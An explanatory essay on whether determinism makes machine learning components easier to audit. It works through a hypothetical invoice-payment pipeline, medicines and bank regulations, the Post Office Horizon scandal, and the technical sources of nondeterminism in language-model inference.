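# Does determinism make machine learning components safer to audit?

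## What determinism is, and why auditors are said to need it

In computing, a system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A program that calculates income tax from a table of rates is deterministic, while one that shuffles a playlist usually is not. Machine learning components, which are trained models that each do one job inside a larger system, can be either. An audit is an examination, by someone independent of the developers, of whether a component is fit for its stated use. Many of the people who build, sell and regulate these components believe that auditors can audit deterministic components but not probabilistic ones.

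The rule is common in trade writing. Shah (2025), in *Deterministic vs Non-Deterministic AI*, a page from the coding-tool vendor Augment Code, writes that "deterministic logic wins" wherever a system must pass a regulatory audit. Irons, in *Determinism Is a Security Feature*, argues that nobody can audit, defend or trust a system that cannot reproduce its decisions. Regulators have taken up the rule too, most clearly in a draft European regulation for medicines manufacturing.

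A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through a chain of three components. Someone scans each paper invoice, and text recognition software turns the image into text giving the supplier, date, bank account and amount. A boosted-tree classifier, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, gives the invoice a fraud score between 0 and 1. A language model receives the text and the score and drafts the decision (pay, query or reject) with a short letter of reasons. One invoice is for €1,840, from a supplier the company has never used before.

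### Same input, same configuration

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines determinism in its guidance on machine learning as identical outputs from identical inputs. But a trained component's output also depends on the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the software versions, the hardware and the settings. A usable definition therefore requires that the same input, under the same stated configuration, always gives the same output.

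Whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model server processes many people's requests together, and that the other requests in a batch can change the result of yours. The server may well be deterministic if the input is the whole batch, but it is not if the input is only your own request.

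A trained model can be deterministic even if its training was random. Developers often start training from random numbers, so two training runs produce different models.

An auditor sees only a finite number of runs, so testing can't prove that a component always gives the same output for the same input. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a component that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of it agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, and eight runs still agree about 43% of the time. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence of determinism under the conditions of the test, but not proof.

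### Four properties that determinism does not guarantee

People call a chatbot unpredictable when it answers one question in two ways, when it invents a citation, and when its refusals give way to a slight rewording. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, an essay on language models, complains of this catch-all use, and "deterministic" suffers from the same problem in reverse. It tends to stand in for four other properties:

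- **Reproducibility:** an auditor who runs a past case again gets the recorded result.
- **Predictability:** an auditor can say in advance, with a stated error, how the component will behave on inputs it has not yet met.
- **Robustness:** small or irrelevant changes to an input do not change the output.
- **Intelligibility:** a person can follow how the component gets from input to output.

Reproducibility is the concept closest to determinism. Suppose the classifier scored the €1,840 invoice at 0.71 in March, and the company retrained it in June without keeping the old version. Both versions are deterministic, so an auditor who tests the invoice in September gets 0.44 every time, but can't reproduce the 0.71 from March. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes current from historical outcome reproducibility, and the invoice's score has only the current kind.

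A component can also be both random and reproducible. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that deliberately picks some of its actions at random. For each interaction, the software starts a new pseudo-random generator, a routine that turns a starting number (the seed) into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. It builds the seed from a key for that interaction and an application ID, and it logs which version of the decision policy it used. Anyone who has the key, the ID and the policy can repeat the draw and get the same action.

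Cryptographic hashes are the clearest example of deterministic functions whose outputs are hard to predict. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out public algorithms that turn any message into a short string called a digest. The algorithms have to be deterministic because a recipient checks a message by computing its digest again. Yet any change to the message will almost certainly give a different digest, and NIST calls it computationally infeasible to work back from a digest to a message. Seeing a million digests doesn't help someone guess the next one, so they have to run the algorithm to find it.

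If a component is deterministic, an auditor can make it predictable by running every possible input once and recording the outputs in a table, as Shah recommends. This works for a function of three yes-or-no fields, which needs eight runs. But a black-and-white scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with 301,030 digits. An auditor of the text recogniser therefore has to infer how it will treat untested inputs from the ones tested, and knowing that each input always gives the same output doesn't help with that inference.

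Ordinary software has the same difficulty. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. *"Determinism" is the Biggest Cope in AI Adoption* (2026) concludes that nobody could ever guarantee error-free software. This goes too far. The theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but engineers do prove things about particular ones. Still, the theorem holds for deterministic programs, so determinism cannot be what makes a program's behaviour predictable.

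The hash is an extreme case because its designers set out to defeat prediction, whereas training generally pushes a classifier towards treating similar invoices alike. The example shows that a deterministic function can be hard to predict, but we can only find out how predictable a given classifier is by measuring it.

Random procedures can be predictable in bulk. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Edward Felten describes an airport that picks 5% of passengers at random for a search. Nobody can predict who will be picked next, but out of 10,000 passengers the airport will search about 500, and 95% of the time the number will be between 457 and 543. EASA defines predictability as the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast, and gives lack of information and excessive complexity as examples of what limits it.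 Both also make deterministic systems harder to predict.

Robustness concerns what happens when the input changes. EASA writes the idea (under the name "stability of the model") as

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon,$$

which means that inputs closer together than δ give outputs closer together than ε. Determinism covers only the case where $x'$ and $x$ are identical. Shah's own model of an auditable system, a few lines of code that flag fraud, shows the gap. It returns "high risk" for any amount above 10,000, so one extra cent can move a payment from the lowest category to the highest. That filter is deterministic and anyone can read it, and it still isn't robust at the threshold. The boosted-tree classifier contains hundreds of such thresholds, and the training algorithm chose all of them.

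Determinism is also distinct from intelligibility. A large neural classifier with frozen weights can repeat its output exactly, yet nobody can read a reason off the millions of multiplications between the image and the label. A short decision tree with a random tie-break is easy to understand but not deterministic. For example, a tree might check whether the supplier is new and whether the amount exceeds €1,000, then send the invoice to one of two equally suitable reviewers by coin toss. A clerk can learn the whole procedure in a minute and still not know which reviewer will get the next invoice. Computerised lotteries are a real example. Kroll, writing for the LSE, observes that a reviewer with all the code can confirm that it makes a random selection, but cannot reproduce a particular draw without the state of the machine at the time of the draw.

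Some tools that explain models are themselves random, which adds a further complication. In *From Accuracy to Auditability*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two tools that rank the input features behind a score. They trained boosted-tree models, which they class as black boxes, on two public credit datasets, froze them, and ran each tool 30 times on each of 50 applicants. One of the tools, KernelSHAP, estimates each feature's share of the score from a random sample of feature combinations. With 100 samples, its top-three lists overlapped by 0.76 on average in one dataset and 0.71 in the other, where overlap is the number of features common to two lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

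Zhou and colleagues interpret the 0.76 overlap as roughly one run in four giving a different list, which probably understates the disagreement. Replacing one of the three features cuts the overlap to 2/4, so if most of the differences are single replacements, nearly half of the comparisons disagree. TreeSHAP, which computes the shares exactly from the structure of the trees, scored 1.00 throughout. The invoice classifier can therefore have a repeatable explanation, though having a ranked list of features is much less than being able to follow several hundred trees.

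### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

The term "probabilistic", in the other half of the rule, is also ambiguous. It may mean that a model outputs a probability, that its developers fitted it statistically to data, or that its output varies between runs. Only the last meaning is the opposite of "deterministic".

Logistic regression, one of the oldest classifiers in use, is probabilistic in two senses out of the three. A simple one for invoices might compute

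$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -3 + 0.5 \times (\text{amount in thousands}) + 1.5 \times (\text{new supplier}).$$

For the €1,840 invoice, $z$ is −3 + 0.92 + 1.5 = −0.58, and $p$ is 0.36. The output is a probability and the coefficients come from past invoices, but $p$ is 0.36 on every run.

Cowan (2025), in *On the empirical and non-deterministic nature of AI systems*, sorts software by whether engineers establish its correctness through logic or measurement, and by whether it gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. Cowan, who works on AI at the bank NatWest, classes logistic regression and gradient boosting as systems that give repeatable outputs but whose correctness must be judged statistically. If a model scores an invoice 0.36 every time, that consistency is no evidence that 36% of such invoices are fraudulent. The table applies the three meanings to Cowan's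 examples.

| System | Outputs a probability | Fitted to data | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | No | No | No |
| Estimate of π from random points | No | No | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boosted-tree classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model that draws its words at random | Yes, for each next word | Yes | Yes |

Sales material often confuses these meanings. Shah describes non-deterministic models as ones that inject "randomness or learned parameters", which would include every trained model. The sample code on that page defines a network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and normally does nothing afterwards.

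### The case for the rule

Kumar (2026), in *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, gives a much better argument for the rule than the vendors do. Kumar starts with a disputed decision that a court or regulator has to reproduce, verify and let someone challenge, using only the information that existed at the time. For that to work, the record must determine the decision. Kumar calls this requirement record-determinism and writes it in the notation of information theory as $H(D \mid R) = 0$, which means that no uncertainty about the decision $D$ remains once the record $R$ is known.

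Suppose a company's record of an invoice holds the scan, the fraud score and the instructions to the language model. When the model is run repeatedly on that record, it drafts "reject" nine times in ten and "query" one time in ten, so the remaining uncertainty about its output is 0.47 bits. A supplier whose invoice was rejected can fairly ask why the model didn't draft "query" instead. If the company had also recorded the seed and the exact configuration, and nothing else varied, the uncertainty would be zero.

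Kumar accepts this remedy. Probabilistic techniques qualify as long as the record captures every source of randomness, so the requirement applies to the component and its record together and excludes less than the paper's title suggests. The record must also include what went into the decision, because a log of only the outcome would satisfy the formula without letting an auditor verify anything. Kumar limits the result to audits by replay, as distinct from statistical audits of whole populations.

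The argument for determinism is stronger when someone might abuse the system deliberately. A passenger picked for an airport search cannot tell whether the choice was random or motivated by a grudge, since a random draw could have put anyone among the 5%. If the algorithm is deterministic and public and its inputs are known, anyone can easily check the result by running the algorithm themselves. Felten's CITP post adds that cryptography can make a random selection checkable afterwards, but only if the system is designed for it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), on AI agents that use software tools, argues that if nobody can regenerate an agent's output even approximately, no later software check can separate authorised behaviour from unauthorised, except when the agent runs inside trusted hardware.

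Some of the disagreement is over what "auditability" means. Zhou and colleagues define it as the ability to reconstruct and independently verify any decision afterwards, which makes reproducibility a requirement by definition. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the word for any technical or organisational features of a system that make an audit possible. On that definition, reproducibility counts towards auditability only if it helps with some part of the audit.

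Determinism helps auditors find faults. Suppose the company wrongly rejects the €1,840 invoice, and the auditor suspects that the recogniser read the amount as €7,840. If the components are deterministic, the auditor can correct the amount, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the remaining steps. If the rejection disappears, the misreading caused it. But if the language model rejects that invoice in 70% of runs whatever the amount, a single run without a rejection is weak evidence, because 30% of runs would end that way anyway. The auditor would need three such runs in a row to make chance an unlikely explanation, since that would happen only 2.7% of the time (0.3³) if the amount made no difference.

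Repeated tests rest on the same logic. Developers keep a file of old inputs with approved outputs, rerun the inputs after every change, and investigate any difference in the outputs. arc42's *deterministic behavior for medical imaging*, a sample requirement from a reference site on software quality, calls for at least 99.9% of classifications to be bit-identical when a tester reruns a batch of 1,000 requests. It also allows no result to change when 500 samples are processed in ten different orders.

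### The auditor's jobs

Rerunning old decisions is only part of an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* lists fairness, security and performance among the things that AI audits assess, over the whole life of a system. For the invoice system the work comes to six jobs:

1. Find out which rules apply to each of the three components, and what those rules demand.
2. Get each component to give the same output twice under a stated configuration.
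3. Replay a past decision, such as the rejection of the €1,840 invoice, and compare the result with the record.
4. Estimate the failure rate, which is the share of next month's invoices on which a component will give an unacceptable output.
5. Search for the worst cases, including invoices that a fraudster has altered on purpose to get past the recogniser or the classifier.
6. Audit again after the company retrains the classifier or the supplier of the language model updates it.

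## What regulators ask of deterministic and probabilistic models

Regulators demand determinism most plainly in medicines manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which sets out how factories must make medicines.

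PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers trained models in critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they stop learning before use, and must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that might give different outputs for the same input "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models.

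"Probabilistic" here means only that the output varies between runs, so a boosted-tree classifier with frozen weights counts as deterministic. The draft presents the exclusion of language models as a consequence of its identical-outputs rule, but whether a language model gives identical outputs for the same input depends on its settings and on the machines that run it. If a manufacturer got one to do so every time, the model would meet the definition of deterministic and still be banned.

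The ban also depends on what the component is for. Suppose the company with the invoice system makes tablets. Paying a supplier has no direct effect on patients, so the language model may still draft letters as long as a qualified person is responsible for checking them. Now suppose the company uses the same three components to process the quality certificates that arrive with its raw materials and decide which deliveries to accept. That use is critical, so the company can't use the language model, but it can still use the recogniser and the classifier if they are static and repeatable.

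### What a deterministic model still has to show

Most of the draft's six pages concern models that already meet its determinism requirement. Before any testing, the manufacturer must describe the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, divide them into subgroups such as factory sites or types of defect, and set the pass marks. The test data must represent all of those inputs, with enough cases for adequate statistical confidence, and the manufacturer must verify the labels, for instance by having several experts check them independently.

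People who train the model must not have had access to the test data. If a firm is too small to separate these roles, someone who might have seen the data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. This guards against overfitting, where a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. An overfitted model can give the same output for the same input every time, and it would score very well if tested on examples it had already seen.

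The pass marks must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. If clerks misread one amount in 200, the text recogniser has to do at least as well, but the organisation can set that pass mark only if it has counted the clerks' mistakes.

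The manufacturer must also record which features of an input contributed to a decision, and have someone review whether those features are relevant before approving the test results. A model that inspects photographs of tablets might correctly reject a damaged batch, but because of a shadow that fell on it. It would do so consistently, and only the review of features would reveal the problem.

If a model outputs a confidence score, the system should log it, and the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. For the invoice classifier, confidence is lowest in the middle of the scale. If the company had automated decisions for all scores below 0.3 and above 0.7, the €1,840 invoice would have been handled automatically in March, when it scored 0.71, but sent to a person after the retraining, when it scored 0.44.

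Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to keep it under change control, monitor its performance for problems such as a failing lamp above a camera, and check that the inputs still resemble those it was tested for. A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a drug company whose AI tool graded the risk of manufacturing incidents. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site too. It relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and graded incidents without them low or medium, including some that should have been graded high.

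Quality staff had approved every grading because each looked plausible on its own. The reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of results site by site. Bhandari doesn't report whether the tool was deterministic, but it hardly matters, because the company would have learned nothing about the other gradings by repeating any one of them.

Determinism makes two of the draft's requirements easier to meet. Manufacturers must keep their test data and records, so an inspector can rerun the tests on a deterministic model and expect exactly the recorded results. They must also be able to detect unauthorised changes to the model, and a simple way to do this is to rerun old inputs and compare the results with the approved outputs.

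### A random tool in the deterministic rulebook

The PIC/S draft recommends techniques such as SHAP and LIME for reviewing features. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single decision. The software makes many copies of the input, randomly changes their features, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. Because the changes are random, a second run on the same frozen model can give a different explanation.

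Take the €1,840 invoice again, and suppose that having a new supplier raises the fraud score of similar invoices by 0.10 on average, while having a foreign bank account raises it by 0.08. LIME estimates each effect by comparing copies with and without the feature. Suppose also that the scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that LIME makes 100 copies, half with each feature and half without. Leaving aside the weighting by closeness, the standard error of each estimate is

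$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.04.$$

The two effects are 0.02 apart. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, LIME will rank the features in the wrong order in about 36% of runs. With 5,000 copies, the standard error falls below 0.006, and the wrong order appears in about 0.6% of runs.

The company could fix the seed so that LIME always makes the same copies. The ranking would then be the same every time, but with an unlucky seed it would always be wrong. Making more copies reduces the error.

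The draft's identical-outputs rule applies to the model, and LIME is only a tool for examining the model, so there is no formal contradiction. But the draft evidently allows a random measurement as evidence about a critical model, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim that nobody can audit anything random.

### The exclusion under review

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is responsible for the annex, has since reopened the question. The draft received about 1,300 public comments, according to notes of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that might allow language models even in critical applications, and the regulators took no position.

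EMA held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. The first is "How could we accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models in Annex 22?" Another is whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of human oversight and guardrails (technical checks on what a model does) would be enough. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations lead all six topics, so the drafting group heard the technical case largely from bodies whose members make medicines and would like to use these models.

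The published exclusion is still a proposal. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission, and on 4 November Pharmaceutical Online described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording might change.

Drapeau argues well against requiring identical output. Drug makers already validate processes that vary, such as potency assays that measure a medicine's effect on living cells. They establish how much the results vary, set limits, and monitor whether the process stays within them. On this view, a random component should be validated the same way.

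Drapeau also thinks language models are hard to validate for other reasons. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's account of its own reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The probability the model assigns to a word doesn't measure whether the statement is true. The vendor may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

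All four problems would remain if the language model gave the same answer every time. Its answers would still be untested on unfamiliar cases, and a vendor could still replace one repeatable model with another. The draft may therefore be right to keep language models away from critical decisions, but for the wrong reason. Identical output is an attractive criterion because an inspector can test for it easily, and for now it tends to separate small frozen classifiers from large hosted models. It would no longer separate them if vendors began selling language models that always give the same output for the same input.

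### American bank guidance

Bank supervisors in the United States make a different distinction in their guidance on model risk management, the practice of validating, monitoring and governing models whose errors could cause loss. The main guidance was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until 17 April 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, according to the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

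The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that are not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models.

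This definition includes the word "deterministic", but determinism doesn't decide what counts as a model. The guidance covers the invoice classifier, which is deterministic, and excludes rule-based software because it lacks a theory. For example, two banks might use identical code to block every payment above €10,000, one because a director liked the round number and the other because a statistician found that fraud becomes more common above that amount. Under a literal reading, only the statistician's rule could be a model, although a single threshold is hardly complex and supervisors would probably ignore both. The distinction still makes sense because the statistician's rule rests on an estimate, which can be wrong or go out of date.

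Both documents leave out language models, but with different consequences. The medicines draft says manufacturers should not use a language model in critical work, whereas the bank guidance lets each bank decide what controls a language model needs. The table shows how both documents apply to the invoice system and, for comparison, to a simple payment rule.

| Component | PIC/S draft, in critical use | Federal Reserve guidance |
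|---|---|---|
| Rule that blocks payments above €10,000 | Outside the annex, since nobody trained it | Outside the guidance |
| Text recogniser | Allowed if static and repeatable | Doubtful, since its output is text and not an estimate |
| Boosted-tree classifier | Allowed if static and repeatable | Covered |
| Language model | Not allowed | Outside the guidance; the bank chooses the controls |

SR 26-2 is also weaker than a rule. Regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

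In April the OCC also announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". By June, examiners were questioning banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks published a shared set of questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction on agentic AI, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

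### Validating a classifier

The Federal Reserve guidance divides validation of the models it covers into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Determinism helps with each to a different degree.

Conceptual soundness means that a model's design makes sense, including its assumptions and choice of data. Suppose the company trained its classifier on past invoices, labelling an invoice fraudulent if staff had investigated it and confirmed fraud, and honest otherwise. If staff mostly investigated new suppliers, frauds by old suppliers went into the training data as honest invoices. The classifier learned to treat old suppliers as safe partly because staff had rarely investigated them. A reviewer can discover this by asking where the labels came from, but not by rerunning the classifier.

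The guidance accepts that for some models, measuring how the model uses its inputs or comparing it with other models is more practical than evaluating its theory. A deterministic classifier makes the measuring easier because a reviewer can change one input and rerun the model just once to see the effect.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. For example, the classifier might give 200 of last year's invoices an average fraud score of 0.70. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about 140 of those invoices should be fraudulent. If investigators check all 200 and find 60 fraudulent, the true rate is 0.30, and the classifier overstated the average risk by 0.40.

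A rerun would return the same 0.70 average, which wouldn't help find the error. A little randomness wouldn't have hidden the error either. If each score varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 200 scores would have a standard deviation of only $0.05/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.0035. Determinism does let a second team recompute the comparison and get exactly the same figures, which is convenient when the two teams disagree.

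Determinism helps most with ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Suppose the share of invoices scoring above 0.6 rises from 2% in May to 5% in June. The company reruns a fixed set of old invoices and gets exactly the same scores as before. The classifier evidently hasn't changed, so the rise is probably due to a change in the incoming invoices.

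The company still needs someone to investigate a sample to find out whether fraud has increased or a large supplier has merely redesigned its invoices. The monitoring tasks listed in SR 11-7 included comparisons with other models and process verification, which means checking that every part of a model works as designed. Exact reruns suit process verification very well, but a model can work as designed and still give bad estimates.

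### Britain and Canada

Other bank supervisors give determinism even less weight. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, defines "model" to include qualitative outputs as well as numbers. The Bank also tells banks to consider applying model controls to deterministic methods, such as decision rules, that fall outside the definition but are complex and materially affect business decisions. A complicated set of payment rules could therefore receive much the same scrutiny as a classifier.

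Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions takes a similar approach in its Guideline E-23, which applies from May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods and does not require outputs to be repeatable. Under either definition, the language model that drafts the payment decisions could count as a model, in which case the bank would have to validate it.

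### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office scandal shows why a supervisor might want to examine ordinary software too. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by ICL and later Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, repay any shortfall. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 of them, largely on the basis of Horizon's figures.

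Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall had to produce some sign of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

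In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version was not "remotely robust". One of the bugs was discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. When a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen failed to close, and each press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

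The Dalmellington bug was a mistake in the program's logic and involved no randomness. Another bug, first noticed at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, shows that conventional software can also be nondeterministic. When one terminal stopped receiving updates from the others, staff could accept the same transfer twice. The result depended on the state of the connection between the terminals as well as on what the staff typed, so an investigator who repeated only the typing might not have reproduced the error.

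The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the others in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it. The Ministry suggested that any new rule should apply to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's, but not to routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

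## Making a component give the same output twice

A language model's output, like Horizon's Callendar Square bug, can depend on more than what the user types. Random draws, settings the user never sees, and how busy the server is can all change the model's output. To get the same output twice, an engineer has to find each of these hidden inputs and either hold it constant or remove its effect.

### Temperature and seeds

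A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how much probability goes to tokens other than the most likely one.

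Suppose the model is about to output its decision on the €1,840 invoice. It gives the token "query" a score of 2.0, "reject" 1.9 and "pay" 0, and we can ignore all other tokens.

| Temperature | "query" | "reject" | "pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 44.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | about 1.5 in a billion |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature T, "query" is exp(0.1/T) times as likely as "reject". This ratio is 1.1 at a temperature of 1 and 2.7 at 0.1, and it grows without limit as the temperature falls. At 0.1 the model still rejects this invoice in more than a quarter of runs, so a low temperature is no substitute for zero. The formula is undefined at zero, so when the temperature is set to zero, software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

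At temperatures above zero, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 to pick a token. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.490 gives "query", one between 0.490 and 0.934 gives "reject", and anything higher gives "pay". The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, so reusing a recorded seed reproduces it. If the seed gives 0.62, the model will draft "reject" on every run. In principle, a seed makes a model repeatable at any temperature, as long as the probabilities don't change.

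Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, tested this on three large models at a temperature of 0.6. They ran 32 prompts with a fixed seed, first one at a time and then all together, on a server they had modified to keep the probabilities identical. Every prompt gave the same tokens both times, though the answers were at most eight tokens long.

Reusing the seed isn't enough to reproduce a run from partway through if the program has already used some of the random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved copies of a simulated software environment in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. They restarted each copy with the original seed, and in 20 of 24 cases it behaved differently from the original run, because the generator had gone back to the start of its sequence. Copies of the same state always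 agreed, so a tester who compared only the copies would have found nothing wrong. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the generator's position, all 24 matched the original.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but many language models still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Part of the reason is that computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition.

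The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because the computer may round after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in ordinary computer arithmetic, where adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

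Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of additions in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the operations language models use to generate text add numbers in a fixed order for a given input, contrary to a popular theory that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits each time.

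The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is processing together. The GPU's programs, known as kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao and colleagues describe a simple case with two processors and a sum of four numbers. With one request, each processor adds one pair and the kernel combines the results. With four requests, each processor has enough work to take whole sums and add each one from left to right. The three-digit computer would therefore return 1,010 for a request when it is quiet and 1,000 for the same request when it is busy.

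In a real model the discrepancies are usually tiny, and they affect greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are almost tied. A change in the fourth decimal place can turn "query" into "reject" if their scores are 1.9001 and 1.9000, but not if they are 2.0 and 1.9. Sampling with a recorded seed has the same weakness, since a random number of 0.4901 is so close to the boundary between "query" and "reject" that a slight shift in the probabilities would change the token.

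*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several types of GPU, batch sizes and models. Different models showed similar amounts of variation. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers were also more likely to stay the same, because they had fewer tokens that could change. If one token in 10,000 flipped, a one-word decision would almost always repeat, but a 300-token letter would change in about 3% of runs, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would change in about 63%.

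One changed token can change everything after it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

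### Keeping the order of addition fixed

The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, but that wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which split each sum the same way at every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Deterministic serving is slower. In a test with a model of 8 billion parameters on one GPU, standard serving software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. Developers of serving software soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used server program. vLLM, a competing program, now has one too.

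Others have since measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When just one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

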